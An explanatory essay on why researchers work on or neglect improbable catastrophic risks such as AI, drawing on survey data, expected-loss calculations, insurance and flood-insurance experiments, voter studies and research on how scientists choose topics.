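# Why researchers work on, or neglect, catastrophic risks they judge improbable

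## Why the question arises, and the terms it needs

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The narrower term "existential risk" means a chance of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Small groups of researchers spend their careers on such risks, often believing that the disaster they study will probably never happen. Many more scientists work in related fields and agree that these risks matter, but study something else.

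The gap is easy to see in AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 54 per cent called alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend) a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Yet Silva (*Whose Safety?*, 2026) found that AI safety research made up only 0.5 per cent of papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences in 2020 and 6.4 per cent in 2025.

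The low numbers may have an innocent explanation. Most respondents to the 2023 survey thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. A person can consistently believe that a danger is grave and that little can be done about it for now. The numbers might reflect that judgement, or they might reflect pay, habit and a feeling that the problem is somebody else's. Some arithmetic is needed before we can distinguish these explanations.

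### Expected loss, and three probabilities that people confuse

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. *Against the De Minimis Principle*, an article on whether decision-makers may ignore very small risks, defines risk as this product.

In an invented case, a disaster that would kill ten million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, so the expected loss is 10,000 lives. This figure is an average over the two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it lets us compare this danger with others on the same scale. If a field of 100 researchers cuts the risk by one hundredth, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000, it saves 100 lives in expectation, or one per researcher over however much of their working lives the result took.

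Three separate probabilities go into that answer. One is the chance that the catastrophe happens, here 1 in 1,000. Another is the chance that research could make it less likely. In the example this appears as a cut of one hundredth, which could mean a sure but tiny improvement or a 1 per cent chance that the field finds a complete fix; the expected saving is the same. Then there is the chance that one particular researcher's work makes the difference. If the credit falls evenly on all 100 people, that chance is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100 times 1 in 100, which is 1 in ten million. Saving one life in expectation is, in this case, a one-in-ten-million chance of saving ten million people. (Whether chances that small should steer anyone's career is itself in dispute.)

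People confuse these three figures without noticing. A researcher who answers "5 per cent" in a survey has given only the chance of the catastrophe, and deciding what to work on also requires the other two figures. The reverse mistake is to conclude that the field is pointless because "my own work will almost certainly change nothing". That is true of everyone in the example, but the field is still worthwhile if 100 lives are worth the effort of 100 people.

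The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If nothing researchers could learn would change the odds, the expected loss is still 10,000 lives, but the field saves nobody. If the risk can be cut as before, but each of the 100 researchers could save three lives by working on vaccines instead, then each one who joins the field saves two fewer lives in expectation. Someone who accepts the 1-in-1,000 figure, and cares about the risk, would then be right to stay away. They would be wrong to do so if the alternative saved only a tenth of a life. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 20, the same proportional cut would save 50 lives per researcher. This makes the survey answers in AI hard to dismiss if research can reduce the risk by a similar fraction, which is a big assumption.

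People also use "improbable" for anything from one in a billion to one in ten. For a disaster that kills ten million people, the expected loss is a hundredth of a life at one in a billion and a million lives at one in ten. Two researchers who both work on "an improbable catastrophe" may therefore be doing work with almost nothing in common, and comparing them requires the actual probabilities. Estimates of those probabilities are also unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. AI researchers have more quantitative training and may give steadier estimates, but Grace and colleagues do not rule out a similar effect, of some size,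 among the AI researchers they surveyed.

### Neglect and justified low priority

Neglect means putting less effort into a problem than its expected loss and the chance of reducing that loss would justify. Low effort alone is not neglect, because it is sometimes correct.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, shows how both verdicts can come out of one calculation. Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a society that can give up some consumption now to reduce a one-off risk of extinction that falls due after a number of years. The model places no value on future generations, only on the people already alive. Spending nothing turns out to be best, approximately, when

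*ξ* × *T* × *WTP* < 1.

Here *T* is the number of years until the catastrophe would occur. *WTP*, the willingness to pay, is the value of the expected loss of life from the removable part of the risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP per person. *ξ*, the effectiveness of spending, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

In the baseline case, extinction has a probability of 1 per cent, and half of that is removable. Jones starts from the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers use for the value of a life. After discounting, and after subtracting the ten years that pass before extinction would occur, a life is worth roughly 120 times a year's consumption. Willingness to pay is then half of 1 per cent of 120, or 0.6. With *T* at ten years and *ξ* at one half, the product is 3, well above 1, and the model's full solution is to spend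 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. The best spending falls to zero if the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, which lowers the product to 0.3, or if the risk stays at 1 per cent but money is five times less effective at reducing it.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with the inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 65 per cent of them the best policy was to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, and in 33 per cent it was to spend nothing. The average across all the simulations was 8.1 per cent. The 33 per cent is the share of Jones's assumed combinations of inputs that favour spending nothing, not the probability that the risk from AI deserves no money. The ranges for effectiveness are also assumptions, because there is no record of how much extinction risk each dollar has reduced. The model does show that a low risk combined with ineffective remedies can justify doing nothing,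 even when human extinction is at stake and the value of each life is set high.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to the far future, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. But their argument is about government spending, and a researcher deciding what to do next year has the narrower problem of working out how much one more person would add.

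A common shortcut is to look for problems that few people work on, on the theory that early workers make the easiest gains and leave less for later ones. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on how to compare causes, objects that people shouldn't assume such diminishing returns. The objection seems right for research. The first scientist in a field may have no instruments, no data and nobody to check the work, so the fiftieth may achieve more. A field may also have few workers because able people looked at it and found nothing to do. Conversely, a field with thousands of workers can still be neglected if the expected loss is large enough and more work would reduce it.

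### How to measure effort

Effort can be measured in papers, people or money, and these measures give rather different results for AI safety. Papers are the easiest to count, but the count depends heavily on the definition. In Silva's study, a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and put each into a single class, with "AI safety" covering work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva objects that this kind of definition leaves out racial harm, and describes the choice of definitions as the study's main design decision. *Brainrot* (2026), an article on AI risks that its authors consider overlooked, used a broader definition of safety at an overlapping set of conferences and counted about 12 per cent of 2025 papers as safety work, nearly double Silva's share. The Emerging Technology Observatory's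 *AI safety* page has a wider scope still, covering English-language articles in general. It lists 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, whereas Silva found 2,182 safety papers from all countries in 2020 to 2025.

None of these counts separates work on catastrophe from other work. A paper on why a chatbot gives dangerous advice may count as safety research whether its author fears extinction, wants a better product or needs a thesis topic. So a rising share of safety papers is weak evidence that more researchers are acting on a fear of catastrophe.

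Counting people measures more directly who chose to work on what. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, 300 of them in technical research, and about 1,100 in 2025. It listed organisations and added up their staff, but a reader replied that dozens of organisations were missing. Such a list will also tend to miss a professor who works on the subject for a third of the week. Funding is even harder to measure, because grants are often public but company spending on salaries and computing for safety mostly is not.

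### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

Problem choice is a researcher's decision about which question to work on. Three main reasons could explain why a risk gets less work than it deserves.

The simplest explanation for neglect is perceived probability, meaning that researchers leave a risk alone because they think it too unlikely. Interest may rise steadily with the perceived probability, or people may have a threshold of concern, a probability below which they treat a risk as if it had no chance of happening. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, 1977) discussed such a threshold as one explanation for the insurance choices they saw in the laboratory. Botzen, Duijndam and colleagues (*Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, 2022) explain that once people place a probability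 below their threshold, they neglect how bad the outcome would be. Ten million deaths and ten billion then count the same, because both are multiplied by zero. Neglecting a risk in this way differs from accepting it, which involves weighing it first, as a patient does who considers a drug's side effects and takes it anyway.

Career incentives may also lead researchers to neglect a risk, whatever they believe about the danger, because salaries, grants, jobs and publications can reward other work. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, interviewed fifteen people who worked on AI or biotechnology, many of them senior. Several said that technical work pays best and so draws the best problem-solvers away from the political problems around it.

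Professional identity is a researcher's sense of what kind of scientist they are and what their job includes. Nathan and Hyams describe an "engineering mindset", a drive to understand and build things that is strong enough to crowd out interest in how to govern them. One computer scientist told them that colleagues know someone will have to build the institutions to control AI, but think "it's somebody else's job".

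The explanations predict different things:

- If perceived probability drives problem choice, people who give higher odds should work on the risk more often, and their estimates should move before their careers do. A threshold would show up as a jump in effort at some level of probability, with little response to the size of the disaster below it.
- If incentives drive it, effort should follow money and jobs while beliefs stay where they were. Researchers with permanent posts, who have less to lose, should behave differently from doctoral students.
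- If identity drives it, people should turn down the work even when it pays, and training and community should predict who takes it up better than odds or salaries do.

In real cases, these factors are harder to separate. Grace and colleagues noticed that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. Thinking about the risk may raise the estimate, or worried people may think about it more. A long career can also give people a motive to see a danger as serious if they study it, or as remote if they build the technology, so when belief and occupation match, either could have led to the other. Timing doesn't always show which came first, because a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention and money to a risk, can raise estimates and budgets in the same month. The most informative cases are those in which one factor changes and the others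 don't, such as when researchers work on a risk despite putting the odds near zero, or when a field receives funding but doesn't attract scientists.

Researchers' own accounts of their reasons are useful but should be interpreted carefully. The people Nathan and Hyams interviewed often presented themselves as exceptions, saying they were concerned about governance but their colleagues were not. Either scientists care more than they show one another, or those who are concerned are more likely to agree to an interview, and fifteen interviews are not enough to tell which.

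## How people insure against small chances of large losses

Insurance choices show more clearly than research careers whether people ignore dangers because they think them improbable, because an experimenter can set the chance of a loss, its size and the price of protection, and then see who buys it.

The experiments began as an attempt to explain why few Americans in areas prone to floods or earthquakes voluntarily insured their homes, even where the government heavily subsidised the premiums. In *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1977) describe interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, about half of them insured. Many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do. A large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid, so hope of a bailout does not explain why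 those homeowners went without insurance.

### The urns and the threshold of concern

Slovic and colleagues studied the problem in the laboratory. Their subjects imagined drawing a ball from an urn of 1,000 balls, and lost points if it was blue unless they had bought insurance. One urn held a single blue ball, which carried a loss of 1,000 points, and another held 250 blue balls, which each carried a loss of 4 points. The premium was always one point, equal to the expected loss for either urn (1/1,000 × 1,000 and 1/4 × 4). Anyone who dislikes risk should most want cover against the 1,000-point loss, yet subjects preferred to insure against the likely small losses. Kunreuther and Slovic report the same preference in a more elaborate game, in which people ran a simulated farm for five hours, chose crops, fertilisers and insurance each year, and were paid according to their results.

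Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations. One is that each further point of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a loss hurts in proportion to its square root. Losing the one-point premium causes 1 unit of pain, while a 1-in-4 chance of losing 4 points causes half a unit on average, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points causes 0.03. Insurance looks like a bad deal in every case, but much worse for the rare loss. The other explanation is that people ignore a loss when its probability is below their threshold of concern.

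People's explanations of their choices fit the threshold better. In both the survey and the laboratory, they were reluctant to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic see some sense in this, because people have only a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not lead productive lives if they attended to every remote threat. But people also treated insurance as an investment and saw a policy that never paid out as wasted money. That attitude leads to the same choices even if people don't ignore small probabilities.

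The original result has not held up well. *To Insure or not to Insure* (Theil, 2000) reviewed several attempts to repeat it. Hershey and Schoemaker replaced the first experiment's points with money and found the opposite preference. Loubergé and Outreville found that people favoured insuring against rare, large losses when the questions came one at a time and in mixed order. When the same questions came in a group, between 40 and 60 per cent insured against every risk. Theil then offered 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities, stated as losses per thousand, with the stakes in money.

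| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 game (points) | Loss in the Vienna test (money) | Vienna students who insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the preference for insuring small, likely losses was an artefact of the design. That seems right about which risks people prefer to insure, but it doesn't rule out the threshold, because 40 per cent of the Vienna students still declined cover against the rarest and largest loss. Declining isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone indifferent to risk has no reason to either buy or refuse insurance priced at the expected loss. Yes-or-no answers also don't show whether a person who declined would have paid half the price or nothing.

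McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid for insurance against a $4 loss of real money, at chances from 1 to 90 per cent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 per cent, where the expected loss is 4 cents. There the bids split into two groups, with some people offering nothing and others far more than 4 cents. A second experiment kept the chance at 1 per cent and raised the loss to $40. A similar split appeared and lasted through 50 rounds. If people ignored risks below some threshold of probability, they would bid nothing. That fits the zero bids but not the high ones, so a threshold describes at most some of the people.

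### Too much weight and too little

Prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, predicts the high bids. In the theory, people replace a stated probability with a decision weight, which for small probabilities is larger than the probability itself. If someone treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $40 as though it were 4 per cent, the loss has a weighted value of $1.60, and a bid well above the expected loss of 40 cents makes sense to them. The theory gives no firm prediction for probabilities very close to zero, because people may exaggerate a tiny chance or round it down to nothing.

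Part of the conflict can be explained by how people learned the odds. They tend to overweight small probabilities that they read or hear about, and to underweight those they learn from experience. Most people have never experienced the rare event, and they give recent experience too much weight. A house with a 1 per cent annual chance of flooding, for example, has a 90 per cent chance of staying dry for ten years. Similarly, about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine. A parent who reads that figure may be alarmed. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has more expertise and can look up the same figure, but has a 93 per cent chance of never having seen a case, and so may underweight the risk.

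This does not fully account for the split bids, since people who faced the same odds over the same 50 rounds still disagreed. At 1 per cent, 50 rounds pass without a loss about 60 per cent of the time, so experience may have taught them little. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger looked at what else might separate the two groups. People in their experiment could insure against large money losses with very small probabilities, exact for some and ambiguous for others. In both cases, many would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more.

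People's worry predicted how much they would pay for insurance much better than their own probability estimates did. When the experimenters raised the ambiguous probability a thousandfold, payments hardly changed, so people weren't calculating expected losses. A simple threshold, below which people ignore a risk, also fits the results badly unless both probabilities fell on the same side of it. People seem to decide first whether a danger worries them, then pay an amount that has little to do with its probability.

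### Restating a risk over thirty years

If people dismiss a risk because the number is small, a larger number for the same risk might change their minds. A flood with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 99 per cent chance of not happening in any given year. If the years are independent, the chance of no flood in 30 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one flood is therefore

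1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

Kunreuther and Slovic suggested this kind of restatement in 1977, using the example of a 22 per cent chance of at least one loss over 25 years. Researchers later tested it in six online experiments. In the basic version, each participant had $95 and chose between a sure loss of 45 cents and a 1 per cent chance of losing $45. One participant in a hundred played for real money. Some participants saw the chance of a loss in a single round, and others saw the 26 per cent chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. Participants chose 15 times and learned after each round whether the loss had occurred.

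Seeing the larger figure instead of the annual one raised the share of people choosing protection in the first round by 11.7 percentage points. The increase was 15.2 points when the researchers presented the choice as flood insurance, and 12.5 points when losses carried over from round to round. It was only 5.7 points among residents of flood-prone counties, 72 per cent of whom already bought cover when they saw the annual figure. The effect persisted over the 15 rounds, though in the flood-prone group it disappeared temporarily right after a loss.

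The fifth experiment is the most informative about thresholds. Participants saw a 1 per cent annual risk presented as 5 per cent over 5 years, 10 per cent over 10, 26 per cent over 30 or 87 per cent over 200. All four versions raised purchases by 14 to 17 points over the one-year figure, with no reliable difference among them. This could mean that 1 per cent fell below many people's threshold and 5 per cent did not. It could also mean that people sensibly discounted the bigger numbers because they covered more years. The sixth experiment varied the probability and the period separately. Purchases rose with the stated probability, so a single threshold does not fully explain participants' choices. There was also some sign of a weaker response when the period was 200 years.

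Restating the risk over 30 rounds does not make the insurance better value. Thirty rounds of cover cost $13.50, which is also the expected loss over those rounds. Someone who compares the 26 per cent chance of a loss over 30 rounds with a single premium has been misled, although the effect is helpful. Participants who saw both the annual and 30-year figures bought cover slightly less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure, and slightly more often than those who saw only the annual one. This suggests that the 30-year figure both informs people and skews their choices, although the researchers made that comparison after the fact and the differences were only 2 to 3 percentage points.

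### What a flood changes

Outside the laboratory, a disaster leads more people to buy insurance than a statistic does, but the effect fades. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood-insurance policies across the United States over 18 years. After a flood, the number of policies per person in the affected communities rose to a peak about 9 per cent higher than before, then declined until, after nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. A second flood set off the same rise and fall. Price does not explain the pattern, because the federal programme sets premiums by flood zone and does not raise them for people whose homes have flooded.

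New information doesn't explain it well either. Most of these communities had decades of flood records and public flood maps, so one more flood added little information about the underlying risk. Gallagher simulated homeowners who used 50 years of flood history properly, and their beliefs did not change the way actual purchases did. Unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance. Their increase was about a third as large, and it occurred whether or not their own flood history resembled their neighbours'.

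The decline may be due partly to forgetting and partly to people moving house. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, where more of the residents had arrived since the flood. Insurance purchases in a town can therefore fall even if no resident forgets the flood. Later estimates for places where flood insurance is voluntary show a similar but shorter effect. Purchases rise by 7 per cent in the year after a disaster, and the increase is gone after five years.

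Cai and Song (2016), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take up Decisions*, give some reason to doubt Gallagher's reading of the purchases as a measure of how likely people think a flood is. They had people play a game that simulated disasters and then offered them real insurance. The game raised take-up by 9.1 percentage points from a baseline of 20 per cent, about as much as a 45 per cent increase in the perceived chance of a disaster would have done. But the players' perceived probabilities and attitudes to risk had not changed enough to explain the rise, which Cai and Song attribute mainly to the imagined experience itself. This fits the finding about worry, and it means that a surge in precautions after a disaster is poor evidence that people have changed their estimates of how likely disasters are.

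### What voters reward

Governments also spend more readily after disasters than before them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with county results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, which works out nationally at one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending gained no detectable votes.

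Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. This would have cost $6.7 million and saved $49.4 million, or about $7 for each dollar spent. Including discounted savings from later years raised the figure to about $15. They point out that this is an average over past projects, and that the best project the government had passed over would probably save somewhat less.

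Healy and Malhotra considered whether voters failed to reward such a good investment because its benefits came too late for the president who had paid for it, but projects that started and finished within a single term won no votes either. Voters did reward money paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris.

Surveys suggest that the public does want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked people what they wanted. In their own survey of 2,932 Americans in 2021, 69 per cent put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent put relief first. The respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention improved their opinion of a governor 3.3 times as much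 as spending on relief did. A follow-up in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention.

Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots, because survey answers about imaginary governors have no consequences. Voters approved 82 per cent of state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness, against 75 per cent of comparable referendums on all subjects, but there were only eleven preparedness referendums and some followed a disaster. The two sets of findings are still compatible if voters like prevention but rarely notice it. Everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done, whereas few people hear about a levee that held. Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers, thinks the appeal of prevention is intuitive and does not depend on knowing what it saves, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political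 Party* (2026).

Studies elsewhere complicate this. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness*, Hartmann ran an experiment in rural Malawi and found that people did reward imaginary candidates more for relief than for preparedness. Hartmann attributes this to doubt that preparedness will work, since voters value it when it does. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez studied a Mexico City programme that helped households withstand water shortages, and argue that such policies can win votes. By contrast, *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports that a ban on insurers dropping homeowners in wildfire-prone parts of California won incumbents no support overall, though they made modest gains where few people had previously lost their cover.

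### From homeowners to researchers

The insurance results are hard to apply to a researcher choosing a field. An insurance policy is certain to pay out if the flood comes, but a career spent on a catastrophic risk will probably make no difference even if the catastrophe was coming. A threshold of concern could therefore apply either to the chance of the catastrophe or to the chance that the researcher's own work would matter. The median AI researcher puts the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent at which the insurance bids split. If that researcher is rounding one of these chances down to zero, it is more likely to be the chance that their own work would matter. None of these experiments tested that, because the protection they offered always worked.

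The researcher also bears only a tiny share of the loss. Homeowners who refuse subsidised insurance are arguably failing to look after themselves, and explaining this takes some psychology. But self-interest is enough to explain why a scientist passes over work that would mostly benefit eight billion other people. The voters Healy and Malhotra studied behaved in much the same way, rewarding cheques but not shared benefits. Low effort on catastrophic risks is therefore weaker evidence of a threshold than low insurance purchases are.

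Training may help researchers judge the odds, though there is only a little evidence for this. In Loubergé and Outreville's experiment, students who knew some economics of risk gave much the same answers however the questions were arranged, but they were given exact probabilities. Nobody has exact probabilities for advanced AI destroying a civilisation, or even records like those kept for floods, and experts' experience with AI has never included such a disaster. If researchers learn from experience as homeowners do, familiarity with AI could make them underweight the danger.

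Stating a risk over a whole career instead of a single year would help only with dangers that recur. A 1 per cent annual chance of a pandemic becomes a 33 per cent chance of at least one over 40 years. A one-off danger, such as the extinction risk in Jones's model, has no annual chance to add up, so using a longer period does not change the figure.

The results on worry probably apply best to researchers, since the odds in this kind of research are usually ambiguous. They suggest that equally worried scientists should behave alike even when their stated probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, and that a frightening event could draw people into the field without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. The flood data suggest that these recruits may not stay, although a scientist who has spent five years learning a subject has more reason to continue than a homeowner has to renew a policy.

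## What scientists avoid studying, and what it costs them to change subject

A scientist who takes up a new subject needs the approval of funders, journal reviewers and often an ethics board, and then has to live with what colleagues think. In 2002 and 2003 the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 academics at leading American universities about the research they avoided. They were ten sociologists, nine microbiologists, nine drug and alcohol researchers, six neuroscientists, six psychologists who study workplaces and one computer scientist. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) use the title phrase to mean knowledge that researchers consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce.

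### Cautionary tales

Many of the topics researchers avoided were politically sensitive. Drug and alcohol researchers avoided testing whether alcoholics can learn to drink in moderation, because influential groups in the United States accept only complete abstinence. One researcher knew that paying cocaine patients for clean urine samples works very well, but each time he suggested studying it, his group decided against it because they expected the public to object. A microbiologist would not work with primates for fear of animal-rights activists. A psychology student gave up a thesis on sexual harassment because she could not find companies that would let her ask about it.

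Other limits came from inside the discipline. Of those interviewed, 39 per cent said they or their colleagues had chosen not to pursue or publish something because it went against their field's accepted beliefs. One psychologist said that anyone who studied extrasensory perception would "hear whispers in the hall", even though a positive result could be among the most important in psychology. This is probably the closest example to the situation of a scientist considering work on a catastrophe that colleagues find far-fetched. The scientist is free to do the work but may lose their respect.

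Researchers learned these limits mostly from stories. Some were famous, such as the trouble that followed Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Others circulated only within a department or a small field, but researchers said these influenced them just as much. One described a colleague who lost his state funding when a council on drug abuse discovered he was studying controlled drinking. The colleague then left the field. The constraint people mentioned most often was the expectation of trouble. When Kempner asked the cocaine researcher whether anything had happened to prompt his caution, he said it was an intuition and asked her to imagine the story on the front page of the local paper.

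A few punishments can therefore deter many people who have never faced opposition themselves. The insurance experiments suggest that people give too much weight to small probabilities they hear about from others, and scientists may overestimate the danger to their careers in the same way. They can also be wrong about what is off limits. One microbiologist said that nobody in their right mind would apply for a grant on the genetics of race, but other scientists were already studying it by the time the article appeared.

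Most of these researchers also believed in free inquiry. Twenty-eight of the 41 agreed that scientists should seek and report the truth whatever its ethical, legal or social implications, and 37 disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results clash with society's norms. They reconciled this with their own caution partly by accepting rules that protect experimental subjects but rejecting limits on what a properly run study may find. They also tended to blame politicians and an irrational public for the restrictions, and to describe their own avoidance as practical. Kempner and colleagues argue that scientists can keep working in sensitive areas only because they censor themselves. That is plausible for a drug researcher who drops one study to protect the rest, but it doesn't explain the whispers about extrasensory perception, which come from other scientists.

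The interviews show the range of things that scientists avoid, but are little help in estimating how often they avoid them. Kempner approached 95 people, and fewer than half took part. All the participants had successful careers, so anyone driven out of research appears only in other people's stories. The interviews are also a weak guide to AI, because only one participant was a computer scientist.

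### Research that nobody pays for

Some research goes undone because no one with money wants it. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title phrase for research that funders and scientists leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored, even though social movements or other civic groups consider it broadly useful. David Hess, a co-author, had argued in a 2007 book that elites set the agendas of public and private funders, and that research tends to serve the interests of privileged groups because it is expensive. He presented this as a tendency with exceptions, since elites disagree with one another and some studies cost little.

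One of their cases is a dispute about chlorine around the Great Lakes, where scientists had documented threats to wildlife and people from long-lasting chlorinated pollutants. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the American and Canadian governments, called for industry to stop using chlorine for most purposes. They wanted regulators to presume the whole class of chlorinated chemicals dangerous. The chemical industry and the regulators preferred to examine substances one at a time and restrict those that proved harmful.

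There are tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products, too many ever to examine one at a time. Frickel and colleagues call such work "undoable science", and point out that calls for more of it helped to preserve a system that could not succeed. Substitutes without chlorine could feasibly be developed, but few chemists worked on them and little money was available, because the industry had spent a century improving chlorine chemistry. Campaigners proposed that industry should develop the substitutes and be required to show that any chlorinated chemical it kept was essential and safe. They stopped promoting the proposal in the mid-1990s. A 2001 treaty required countries to phase out twelve chlorinated substances, each judged only on the evidence against it, and left thousands of others unregulated.

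Jeff Howard, who studied the dispute, concluded that a gap of this kind can go unnoticed until somebody challenges the usual way of working. People who live beside a polluting factory are well placed to do that. Residents of Norco, Louisiana, had a shared grievance, something to measure and a company to confront. They collected air samples with cheap devices called buckets and found very high concentrations of toxic chemicals, and in 2002 Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there.

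A catastrophe that has never happened has no victims who could organise and no effects to measure, such as polluted air. It could harm almost everyone, so no one group has more reason than others to lead a campaign. The concept of undone science therefore fits such a risk only partly. It fits in that money and trained people follow established subjects, and some groups, including effective altruists, call for more research on AI risk. But these groups speak mainly for people who don't know they are in danger or haven't been born. A group's call for research also doesn't show that the subject is neglected. For example, more testing of individual chlorinated chemicals would have been a poor use of money however many people demanded it.

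### The rewards for familiar work

Scientists also have reasons to prefer familiar topics even when nobody objects to the alternatives. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed about 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers. They assumed that researchers had studied a connection between any two chemicals that appeared in the same abstract. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of these connections repeated ones already in the literature. Another 12.4 per cent linked two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed over the period, even though the ratio of untried to known connections rose from 22 to 188.

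Papers with something new in them attracted more citations. The average was 8.38 for a paper that only repeated known connections, 11.00 for one with a new connection and 12.90 for one with a new chemical. But a new project is also more likely to fail and produce no paper. A scientist who cares only about citations should be indifferent between a new connection and a familiar one when

*p*(new) ÷ *p*(repeat) = 8.38 ÷ 11.00 ≈ 0.76,

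where *p* is the chance that the project leads to a publication. If 80 per cent of familiar projects succeed, for example, 61 per cent of projects on new connections would have to succeed to be as good a bet, and 52 per cent of projects on new chemicals.

Foster and colleagues think the true success rates are probably lower, which would make repetition the better choice, but they can't measure them because failed projects leave no abstracts to count. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had done more novel work than other scientists, and suggest that the hope of exceptional recognition explains why people take the risk of novel work. That hope may do little to draw scientists to catastrophic risks, since a scientist who prevents a disaster may have nothing visible to show for it.

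AI may be making scientists more likely to stay with established topics. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports that Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI tools published over three times as many articles, but that the tools favoured well-tried fields over new ideas.

### How much money it takes to move a scientist

Funders sometimes want scientists to make a larger change of subject than linking two known chemicals for the first time. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets money aside for particular topics and invites applications. Its staff say they use these calls largely to cover topics where the agency has no active grants. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses the calls to estimate how far money can draw scientists away from their usual work.

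Myers measured the distance between a funding call and a scientist's past papers by comparing their topics, giving more weight to rare topics they shared. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying changed with that distance and with the money on offer, allowing for the competition each scientist could expect. Scientists responded to money, but much less than to similarity. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

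Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation in these similarity scores, a typical amount of variation, took about four times the expected grant funding. An early abstract, quoted in *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, put the extra cost at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a surprisingly short distance. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away.

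We can't tell from the estimate why scientists are so reluctant to change subject. They may want to keep using their equipment, single pieces of which often cost more than $100,000, and the expertise they took years to build. Some may simply like their subject. The fourfold price could reflect either reason or both. We also can't infer the price of a much bigger move, such as from vaccines to nuclear war. Still, paying scientists to change direction isn't necessarily wasteful, because Myers found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may be worth more than the additional expense.

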